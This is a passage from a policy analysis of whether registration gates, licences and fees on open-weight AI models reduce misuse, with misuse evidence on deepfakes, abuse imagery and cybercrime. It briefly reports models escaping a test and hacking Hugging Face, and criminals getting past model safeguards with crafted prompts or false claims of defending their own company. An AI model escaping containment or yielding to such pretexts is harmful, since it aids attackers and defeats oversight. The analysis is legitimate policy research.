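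These rules would make little sense as protection against misuse. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, suggests that Meta wanted to avoid the transparency and compliance requirements of the EU's AI Act.

A gate can't apply the exclusion accurately by checking internet addresses. Blocking European addresses would turn away the American company's Paris staff, whom Meta allows to use the model, and still admit an excluded German developer who is visiting New York. In practice, the exclusion mainly restricts European companies that check licences and would have to tell customers which model they use. A hobbyist in Lyon can download an ungated copy with little chance that Meta will find out.

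### Fees and commercial thresholds

A fee restricts access to the weights only if people must pay it before downloading them. For most open-weight models that carry a charge, anyone can download the weights, but some businesses need a further agreement before using them. Under Black Forest Labs' terms for FLUX.2 dev, for example, only commercial users pay, so someone making fake nude pictures at home would not have to.

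Other developers require an agreement only from companies above a certain size. Willison (2026), who keeps a collection of unusual model licences, quotes several of these conditions.

| Model | Who needs permission | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released it | A licence from Meta, at its discretion |
| Devstral 2, from Mistral | Companies with monthly revenue above $20 million | No rights under the standard licence |
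| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | Model-hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over 12 months | An agreement with Moonshot AI |
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Model-hosting businesses with revenue above $10 billion over 12 months | Z.ai's security review |

Meta's threshold of 700 million users looks like an attempt to keep its models from its largest rivals, and Fortune (2023) interpreted it that way when it appeared in the Llama 2 licence. It counts users only in the month before the release, so a company that passes the threshold later doesn't need a new licence for that version.

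#### The GLM-5.3 security review

The condition in the GLM-5.3 licence is the only one in the table that mentions security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It published the weights on 25 August 2026, three days before its own deadline.

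According to the licence condition quoted in Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026), a company must pass Z.ai's review before using the model commercially if it hosts the model for others and its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers, within reason. *GLM-5.3*, an account of the licence by the Italian technology company noze, describes hosting as giving customers meaningful control over a model's inputs, settings or training data. The condition doesn't apply to companies that build the model into a specific feature of a product, or that only relay requests to another host.

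Hardly anyone needs Z.ai's security review. The *GLM-5.3* record on Hugging Face lists the model as ungated, with 442,064 downloads, so a would-be hacker can get the weights without giving a name. A hosting company with revenue of $1 billion can sell access to the model without this review. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard permissive licence that requires no review.

The threshold probably has at least as much to do with bargaining power over large competitors as with safety. The best safety argument for it is that a very large host could make the model available to many more people, but the largest cloud companies are also the most likely to have staff who look for abuse. If Z.ai mainly wanted to keep the model from hackers, it would have had more reason to check small hosts and individual downloaders. Brand and Lambert discuss the threshold alongside the commercial restrictions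 that other leading Chinese developers have introduced.

#### Charging for the download

No prominent developer seems to charge for weights in order to keep out misusers. Charging could help a little. A card payment identifies the downloader better than a name typed into a form, because a bank has probably checked the cardholder's identity and the police can ask the bank for its records. However, a criminal can use a stolen card or pay someone else to buy the model, and a payment doesn't show what the buyer intends to do.

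A fee also deters people to whom the model is worth less than the price. A $50 fee might put off both someone who wants to make a cruel joke on a whim and a student who wants to learn how models work, while a fraud ring that expects to make thousands of dollars would pay it.

The larger problem is that only the first buyer has to pay. If the licence lets people redistribute the model, as Llama's does, one buyer can legally post it for everyone. If the licence forbids this, the developer has to prevent leaks, and a fee gives people who haven't paid another reason to want a leaked copy. Buyers who used their own cards might be more careful with the file, so it is unclear whether a fee would make each buyer more or less likely to leak it. Once a public copy exists, the developer can still demand payment from whoever uses it. Mistral's terms for Devstral 2 explicitly cover copies from third parties.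 But this works only on users Mistral can find, and a company with $20 million in monthly revenue is much easier to find than a person with a laptop.

### Companies and hosts

Licence terms are most effective when the licensee is a company with a known address, money to lose and lawyers who read the terms. The Burlington electric company would probably obey Meta's ban even if nobody checked. Such companies rarely plan to misuse a model, but some provide models to people who do.

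Under its terms for the older Gemma models, Google counts offering a model as a hosted service as a form of distribution, so a cloud company that offers Gemma 3 must bind its customers to the same restrictions. Databricks, which hosts models for other businesses, lists the licences and use policies of the Llama models it offers and makes customers responsible for following them. Unlike Meta, a host has the customer's account and payment details and can stop serving that customer. It may also be able to see how the customer uses the model.

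Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies people who break the rules for its hosted AI products, and it may restrict repeat violators' use of those products or of their whole Google account. For many people, losing a Google account would be much worse than losing the right to run Gemma.

Most of this power, though, comes from the host's own terms rather than the model's licence. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what rules applied to a project using Gemma 4 through Google's service. The answer was that Google's service terms and prohibited use policy applied because Dawid_M was not running downloaded weights. Gemma 4's Apache licence has no such restrictions, but Google can still impose them on its customers.

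Restrictions in a model's licence give the developer leverage over a host that is unwilling to act against misuse. Meta can end the licence of a host that breaks Llama's terms, and the host would then lose the right to offer the model. Meta has no comparable threat against a host that lets people misuse Muse Glimmer.

A licence can also give a host grounds for deleting a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and how its staff publicly cited an underlying project's licence to explain a takedown. As of November 2023, the site's public list contained only ten takedown requests from governments and companies. These examples suggest that licence terms can help people get models removed for reasons other than safety, and that such requests were rare.

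Hosts matter more for larger models. A person can run a model with 13 billion weights on their own machine, without a host. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, so most people who want to use it have to go through a company that hosts it. According to Willison, OpenRouter, a service that connects users to model hosts, listed seven such companies on the day Moonshot AI released the weights. If one host bans a customer for misuse, the customer can try another, unless the hosts share information about banned customers.

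## Freely downloadable models as substitutes

Someone who can't get one model can often use another. A gate's effect therefore depends on both the model behind it and the best ungated model people can download.

### The marginal effect of a gate

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use marginal risk to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. They count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if its developer restricts who may use it. They note that such restrictions are hard to enforce, and give the first LLaMA as an example.

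To work out a gate's marginal effect, let G be the harm a person could do with the gated model and S the harm they could do with the best substitute. Keeping this person out prevents harm of G − S, or none at all if the substitute is just as useful. If the gate stops the person with probability q, its expected marginal effect is

q × max(G − S, 0)

Suppose G is 40 units of harm and S is 38. A gate that stops half of all misusers prevents an average of one unit per misuser, and a perfect gate prevents two. Stricter vetting is hardly worth the effort, because the developer has no control over the other 38 units. If another company releases a slightly better ungated model, even a perfect gate prevents nothing.

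G and S both depend on what the person wants to do. Almost any free model can write a passable phishing email, so G − S is close to zero for that purpose. It may be much larger for breaking into a web browser. General test scores are therefore only a rough guide to G − S. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and bioweapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly compared open models with what people could already use.

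### Gated and ungated models in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight language models can be downloaded without registration or an application. The highest-scoring one is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI put on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The article mentions no application form, and Moonshot AI's page for the previous version, Kimi K3, doesn't have one. Kimi K3's licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the model, with extra conditions for large businesses.

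The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open-Weight Models*. The company's Intelligence Index combines nine tests of skills such as programming, office work and scientific reasoning. Willison reports the licence for Qwen3.8 27B, and Epoch AI, a research group, classifies the licences for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted.

| Model | Gate | Licence | Intelligence Index, November 2026 |
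|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | None reported | Moonshot AI's own, for K3 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | Unrestricted, for V3.2 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | None | Z.ai's own, with a review for very large hosts | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | None | Apache 2.0 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | None | Unrestricted | Not listed |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | None | Apache 2.0 | Not listed |
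| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | None | Apache 2.0 | Not listed |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Automatic approval | Google's own, with a use policy | Not listed |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Manual approval | Meta's own, with a use policy | Not listed |

Artificial Analysis lists one model from each of twelve developers, and Meta, Google and OpenAI are not among them. In *Comparison of Large Open-Weight AI Models*, the company also ranks models with more than 150 billion weights on a second measure, the Progress Index. The first twelve entries have scores from 337, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, down to 314. Llama 3.1 405B is large enough to qualify but isn't among them, and neither is Llama 4.

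An indirect comparison also suggests that the best ungated models are well ahead of Llama. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month that OpenAI released o3, a stronger model that people could not download. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, o3 scores 147.3 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but Moonshot AI has since released two stronger models. By this measure, G − S for Llama 4 is probably zero for most purposes.

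### A substitute on the same day

If Meta refuses someone's request for Llama 3.3, that person can still download Muse Glimmer from another Meta page without giving a name. The compressed file takes about 22 minutes to download on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

Qwen would be just as easy. Willison ran a compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, a file of the same size, after installing one free program. He considers 27 billion weights an excellent size for a reasonably powerful laptop. The newer Qwen3.8 27B scored only one point below GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion weights, on the version of the Intelligence Index in use in August 2026. The refused applicant could probably have a better model than Llama 3.3 running within a few hours. Most of the delay would come from waiting for Meta's decision, which someone who tried Qwen first would avoid.

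Hugging Face faced a similar obstacle in July 2026, though it came from safeguards rather than a registration form. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked the company. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that safeguards on the leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. This use was legitimate, but an attacker could switch models in the same way.

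Some legitimate users can't switch models so easily. The student in France who had paid for courses on Llama needed that particular model, as would a researcher trying to reproduce an experiment on it. Companies may also rule out Qwen and DeepSeek because they are Chinese. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert as writing that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use these models for that reason. A fraudster usually needs only a model that is good enough, and isn't bound by a company's purchasing rules. A gate on a replaceable model may therefore cause more trouble for legitimate users than for misusers.

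### Did gates push users towards ungated models?

DeepSeek and Qwen quickly became popular. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen had 4.6%, or about 14% together. Their true share is probably higher, because this ranking credits a repackaged copy to whoever repackaged it. All Chinese developers together had 17.1%, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads.

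Gates probably don't explain most of this change. The three American companies began losing their share in 2022, before gated models had any measurable share of downloads. Gates were more common by the time DeepSeek and Qwen became popular, so they could have contributed then, but many of the older American models that lost share had no gate.

Licence terms may have had some influence. In the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand, the share of downloads under licences with a use policy fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2024. It stayed at 9.7% in 2025, when the Chinese models did best, so the sample shows no further move away from such licences that year.

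Price and quality explain more of the shift to Chinese open-weight models than download gates do. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that these models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter's customers use models hosted by other companies, so they never encounter a download gate. Axios attributes the shift to businesses choosing cheaper models for work that doesn't need the best one. Longpre and colleagues are wary of OpenRouter's figures because its users and selection of models are limited. But if people moved to Chinese models even where there was no gate to avoid, gates were probably a minor cause at most.

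A better test would compare a model's downloads in the weeks before and after its developer added or removed a gate, since the model's quality would stay the same. Hugging Face has the weekly records, but the comparison would also require the date of each change.

### When there is no substitute

Gating matters more when the gated model can do something that no ungated model can. This was true of AlphaFold 3 until other groups built similar models. For general-purpose models, the best evidence of how long such a lead might last is the lag between open-weight models and the leading closed ones.

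| Evaluator and date | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

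Epoch AI's figures come from its *Open-weight models*. The estimate from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, appears in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed.

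The estimates differ partly because the evaluators used different tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations.

A range of four to eight months seems reasonable, but it is closer to the longest lead a gated model could have over ungated ones than to a typical lead, because developers rarely release the weights of a model that surpasses every closed one. A gated model's lead is the ungated models' lag behind the closed frontier minus its own lag. If ungated models are six months behind the frontier and a gated model is four months behind, the gated model's lead is only two months.

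An average lag can also hide a larger gap in one dangerous skill. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Three months later, the two governments' institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated corporate network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

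The gap in this skill soon narrowed, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August. Anthropic's security researchers, whom Willison quotes, gave it 100 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview, while GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

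If somebody had released a model as capable as Mythos Preview behind a gate in April, the gate would have protected valuable weights for about four months. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A gate could give them that time while letting some of them study the weights.

This assumes that the weights don't leak first. Suppose a substitute will appear after T days and N recipients leak at a combined rate of Nr per day, as in the earlier calculation. The gate then protects the model for an average of

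(1 − e^(−NrT)) / (Nr) days

With a seven-month lead (210 days) and a 1 in 100,000 daily chance that any one recipient leaks the weights, a developer keeps its lead for an average of 189 days with 100 recipients, 88 days with 1,000 and 10 days with 10,000. It would get most of the benefit of its lead if it approved a few carefully chosen recipients, but would lose nearly all of it if it approved everyone who filled in a form.

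### One gate or many

Gates look weak when one developer acts alone, but they might achieve more if the leading developers adopted them together. The Artificial Analysis ranking of large models gives an idea of how many would have to take part. This example assumes, for simplicity, that none of the ranked models has a gate. If DeepSeek gated its model, the highest ungated score would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. If Moonshot AI gated Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest score would fall to 326, for Tencent's Hy4. A gate adopted by one developer therefore withholds almost nothing unless that developer has the leading model.

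Adding more developers to a gating agreement would help surprisingly little, because the nine developers after Moonshot AI score within ten points of one another. If the top eight developers all adopted gates, the best ungated model would still score 316. An agreement would have to include nearly all of the developers, across at least two countries, to have much effect on the general ability of ungated models.

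Fewer developers would have to gate their models to limit access to a rare and dangerous skill. Only one or two open-weight models may have the skill at first, and their developers could agree to gate them while the others caught up. The other developers would have to join before their models reached the same level, so the agreement would need new members every few months.

Coordinated gates would also fail if any one of them leaked, because a misuser needs only one model. Suppose five developers gate equally capable models, and each has an independent 30% chance of a leak before the gates stop mattering. The chance that at least one model leaks is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The developers would also have to forbid redistribution, or users could legally defeat the agreement by re-uploading the models, as with Llama. They could not withdraw the models already available, so an agreement would restrict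 only models better than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Each developer would also have a reason to stay out. Uren reports that Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that the company needed to be open for people to use its models. Such a company could gain the users its competitors turned away. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter in which more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, supported open weights. The signatories could still gate their models, but the letter suggests that few of them are eager to restrict downloads.

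Some developers are trying to limit the danger without restricting who gets the weights. Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. In November, Z.ai offered GLM-5.4 only as a hosted model and said it would publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening". If these measures work, they lower G for everyone who downloads the model, including people who get it from a re-upload. A developer can take them without other developers' cooperation, though someone intent on misuse can still choose a different model.

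## Which misusers a gate stops

A gate stops a misuser only if they can't get past it, can't find an ungated copy, and can't use a different model instead.

### The combined chance

Let d be the chance that a gate refuses or discourages a would-be misuser, c the chance that a person it turns away then finds no copy, and s the chance that a person without a copy then finds no substitute. The share of misusers the gate stops is

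d × c × s

Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

| Case | d | c | s | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers of a popular gated model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Determined misusers of the same model | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Misusers of a vetted model with no public copies or close substitutes | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 77% |

A stricter gate could at most double the first two results, because d can't exceed 1. The availability of copies and substitutes matters much more. If casual misusers had no substitute, the same gate would stop 20% of them. Determined misusers are harder to stop because they have two good ways around the gate. Removing every copy would raise the share of them stopped from 0.1% to only 5%, since nine in ten would still find a substitute.

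The 77% for the vetted model could also fall quickly. If somebody leaked the weights and c fell to 0.02, the gate would stop 1.6% of misusers. If another developer released a good substitute and s fell to 0.1, the gate would stop about 9%.

Each probability applies only to the people whose earlier attempts failed. A person who couldn't find a copy of Llama is probably less skilled or less persistent than average, and so more likely to fail to find a substitute too. Multiplying averages for all misusers would therefore understate how many people the gate stops. The result also measures how many people are stopped rather than how much harm is prevented, so someone who settles for a slightly worse model counts as a complete failure of the gate, even though that model may have a smaller marginal effect.

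### Sexual images of real people

The best evidence about which models people misuse comes from image generation, because people who adapt image models often post the results publicly. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which creators use for models that depict identifiable people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads. Most were adapters for an existing base model. Not all were for sexual images. About 15% had the tag "sexy", but creators had a reason to omit that tag because Civitai prohibits suggestive depictions of real people.

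Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 variants of the Flux and Stable Diffusion model families by hand. They found that 29% of the Flux variants were designed to depict identifiable people, compared with 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Of these deepfake models, 96% depicted women.

Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped the same month. The company probably used automatic approval for the main version, Flux.1 dev, as it does for FLUX.2 dev. If so, the gate may have put some people off, but it did not prevent Flux from becoming a favourite for deepfakes within five months. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the model's popularity to better images and cheaper customisation, which could have outweighed any effect of the gate.

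Filling in the form is also a small part of the work. Making an adapter takes as few as 20 pictures of the person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the celebrity models. Almost half of them had shared one model, and one had shared 975. The average model had about 430 downloads, so one person who gets through a gate can supply hundreds of others. Those people still need the base model, but they can get Stable Diffusion from Civitai too.

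#### Video models

In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues searched Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models for the names of ten popular families of open-weight video models, with and without filters for sexual content. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the sexual models they found on Civitai and the archive. Alibaba generally releases models without a gate, so most of these users probably didn't have to pass one. The counts cover all sexual content, including videos of people who don't exist, so they are only a rough guide to abuse.

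Kamachee and colleagues also compare two image models from 2022. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and a filter that users could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues judge that these measures did not substantially hinder misuse. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only as a hosted model. Users had to verify an email address and state their intentions, much as at a registration gate, but OpenAI could also block requests and suspend accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular individuals on a large scale. Registration probably contributed little to this, since OpenAI had also removed sexual images from the training data.

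Stability AI tried filtering the training data as well, for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 sexual variants of the 2.x models on Civitai, compared with 37,075 of the 1.x models. This 199-fold difference exaggerates the effect of filtering. Their figures imply that the 2.x models also had about one-eightieth as many ordinary variants, so people were making few variants of any kind from them. Some Reddit users said that people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't produce sexual content. They could keep using version 1.5, which shows how a substitute can undo a developer's efforts even when the new model is harder to misuse.

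#### People who never download a model

Many casual misusers never handle weights. They upload a photograph to a "nudify" app, which returns a fake nude picture. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the research company Graphika in which 34 providers of such images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

When a teenager uses one of these apps, only the app's operator encounters the model's gate, and someone who runs a business has a good reason to persist. d is effectively zero for the teenager. The gate could help only by keeping the model from nearly all operators, because the teenager needs just one working app.

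### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as offenders' "tool of choice", which fits Bengio and colleagues' finding about modified image models. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models for making this material, including some trained to produce likenesses of known victims.

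IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, IWF notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. It also notes that the total depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. The true increase could therefore be much smaller or larger than the recorded one. IWF doesn't break its figures down by base model, so they don't show whether offenders prefer ungated models or how they get gated ones.

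Its analysts observed that offenders on some dark-web forums advise one another not to use cloud-based models, such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records and trace them. Some forums ban members who try. This bears on registration because it shows that a threat to anonymity affects what even determined offenders do.

The fear of being traced has led these offenders to use downloaded models, where nobody can watch what they do. They would probably also be unwilling to give Meta or Google their real names, so a registration gate might have a high d for this group, perhaps 0.9. But they already exchange models privately, so c and s would be close to zero and the gate would stop almost none of them.

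### Cybercrime

At the end of 2025, criminals who wanted help with hacking still mostly used hosted models. Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that the main business in chatbots sold to criminals was reselling access to commercial models, using prompts that get around the safeguards. The seller of Xanthorox, a $300-a-month service, claimed to run an unrestricted model on private machines, but the evidence suggested that it used a commercial model such as Google's Gemini.

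Ciancaglini and Sancho also list five malicious programs that request code from an AI model while they run. Only one downloaded the weights, those of an 11-gigabyte OpenAI model, and that program matched a demonstration by researchers at New York University. A gate could slightly hinder this kind of program, because to fetch a gated model from the developer's page it would have to carry an access token, which the host could cancel. Its author could avoid this by having it download an ungated copy.

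Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes growing interest on criminal forums in downloaded models. Forum users wanted to avoid moderation and account bans and keep their activity private. Some had installed two older models, WizardLM 33B Uncensored and OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral, and asked them for ransomware and phishing kits.

The results were poor, and forum members warned that the models made a lot up. They put the cost of a good private system at $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". A registration form adds very little to the money and effort this already takes.

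Better models have since made downloading more attractive. In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, sometimes just by claiming to be protecting their own company, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Jason Baker, a security consultant who described the forums to Axios, added that much of the AI-written malware in circulation wasn't very good and that most criminals lacked the skill to use the models at scale. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, says cybercriminals are shifting to private, local systems.

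Ordinary hacking may no longer require the best models. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* discusses an apparently unskilled attacker who gave vague instructions to two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and let them work out the details. Risky Biz thinks the attacker could now achieve as much with Qwen 3.6 on a personal machine. This judgement is untested, but if it is right, s is close to zero for this kind of crime.

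#### Borrowing someone else's copy

A person can also use a gated model on a stranger's computer. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that over 293 days, SentinelOne and the security company Censys found 175,000 machines in 130 countries that ran models through Ollama and were open to the internet. Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma 2, according to SecurityWeek. Outsiders could use the machines without permission, so someone who connected to one running Llama could use the model without filling out a form or downloading it.

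At least 201 of the machines, about 0.1% of the total, had instructions that explicitly removed safeguards. Most of the machines' owners were presumably ordinary users who had set up their software carelessly. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* lists hacking, fraud and harassment among the potential uses, but finding a model on an open machine doesn't show that anyone used it for these purposes.

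### Did offenders pass the gate?

Reports of misuse rarely explain how the offender got the model. The table gives what is known or can reasonably be inferred.

| Evidence | Model | Gate on the original | How users got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Flux | Probably automatic approval | Not recorded |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | User agreement at its 2022 release | Not recorded |
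| Kamachee and colleagues | Wan 2.x | Probably none | Probably no gate to pass |
| IWF | No breakdown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Check Point Research | WizardLM 33B Uncensored | Manual approval, if the model descends from the first LLaMA | From someone other than Meta |
| Check Point Research | OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral | Probably none | As a derivative |
| Axios | GLM-5.2 | Probably none | Probably no gate to pass |
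| SentinelOne | Llama and Gemma 2 | Registration | Not recorded |

WizardLM is the clearest example of a way around a gate. Its size and age suggest that it descends from the first LLaMA, which Meta had gated. Someone other than Meta fine-tuned and published the uncensored version, so the forum users didn't have to apply to Meta for it. People who openly wanted ransomware were still using it three years after LLaMA leaked.

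None of this evidence identifies an offender who filled in a developer's form. The nearest example is still the maker of the hate-speech chatbot, who claimed to have downloaded LLaMA legitimately. The lack of a confirmed case could mean that misusers avoid forms, but it could equally mean that investigators don't ask about them. It is also hard to interpret the absence of some gated models from the record, because a gate may have kept criminals away from them or criminals may never have wanted them.

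There is no direct evidence that registration reduces misuse, and nobody appears to have measured whether it reduces downloads. The case for a deterrent effect therefore depends on evidence about the effects of small obstacles in other settings.

### Age checks on pornography websites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with substantial adult content to verify that visitors were adults, using government identification or a commercial service. Many other states passed similar laws. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied what people in those states then searched for on Google.

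They compared each state that passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without one that imitates how searches would have developed if the law had not passed. They registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the analysis with different methods and comparison groups, producing 3,200 estimates. Three months after the laws passed, they found:

- 51% fewer searches for the largest website that complied.
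- 48.1% more searches for the largest one that did not.
- 23.6% more searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be in another state.

The increases don't cancel the decrease, because each percentage has a different starting point. Suppose the first website had 100 searches before the law and the second had 60. The first would lose 51 and the second would gain about 29, leaving 22 fewer in total. Lang and colleagues think overall use probably did fall, but they can't say by how much because Google reports searches only on a relative scale. For the published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), they compared the searches with estimates of visits and found that the two rose and fell together.

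The study partly supports both sides of the argument about gates. An obstacle deterred about half the people who would otherwise have looked for the first website, close to the illustrative d of 0.5, but many of them evidently went to a substitute that any search would have found.

The comparison probably overstates how many people registration gates deter, for two reasons. Showing identification to a pornography website is much more unpleasant than giving Google an email address to get Gemma 3, so a registration form should put off fewer people. An age check can also interrupt someone on many visits, whereas a person needs to download a model only once and can then give it to others.

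Most people who avoided the age check were presumably adults who could have passed it but didn't want to give up their privacy. The data don't show users' ages, so Lang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the laws kept out children, as intended. Download counts also don't show who the users are. If a gate halved a model's downloads, the people it stopped might nearly all be students and hobbyists.

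### Making pirated films and music harder to find

Kamachee and colleagues draw on studies of online piracy to argue that obstacles work even when people can get around them. One of these studies concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though the pirated files were still online.

This is evidence about c, the difficulty of finding a copy, not about registration. It supports Bengio and colleagues' view that hosts hinder casual users when they remove copies. It does not support the case for a gate on Llama, because copies of Llama are easy to find.

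Misusers could also respond differently from pirates. A person who fails to find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no legal way to get a fake nude picture of a classmate. Some would give up for that reason, and others might search harder. The rise in sales also doesn't show what share of pirates changed their behaviour, because a small share of a very large group could account for the whole rise.

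### Impulse and persistence

The best argument for small obstacles is that much misuse is impulsive. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers. After thousands of such images of students and others spread through South Korea in 2024, more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers, according to IWF. A boy who wants to humiliate a classmate may lose interest or think better of it if he has to work for an hour first, even if a patient person could overcome the same obstacle.

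This argument is a good reason to make abuse less convenient, but a weak reason to require registration forms. Kamachee and colleagues use it to recommend filtering training data, building in safeguards that are hard to remove, and having websites take down abusive models. These measures affect the apps that teenagers use, or the models behind them. A form on the developer's page affects only people who go there for the weights, and typing in an email address is easier than setting up an image model at home.

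The reply to the argument from impulse is that the people who do the most damage persist despite a gate. Suppose a model attracts 10,000 would-be misusers, of whom 9,900 are casual and 100 are determined. At the illustrative rates, a gate would stop 396 of the casual misusers and have only about a one in ten chance of stopping any of the determined ones. If a determined misuser did 100 times as much harm as a casual one, the gate would prevent about 2% of the total harm. If a determined misuser did 10,000 times as much, as might be the case for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the gate would prevent about 0.14%.

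Stopping 396 people would still be worthwhile, particularly if each of them would have had a victim. A developer might reasonably keep a form for that reason alone, provided it didn't turn away too many legitimate users. But determined misusers supply the casual ones by posting copies, training adapters and running apps. If one of the 100 determined misusers posted a copy that was easy to find, c for the casual misusers might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the gate would stop 99 of them instead of 396.

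## Stricter vetting, traceable copies and locked weights

One determined misuser who gets through a registration gate can post the weights for everyone else, so a gate meant to limit access has to do more than collect names. A developer can verify applicants' identities, require an institution to take responsibility for them, approve very few, and forbid redistribution. It can also mark each recipient's copy to make it traceable, or encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved machines.

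### Checking people and institutions

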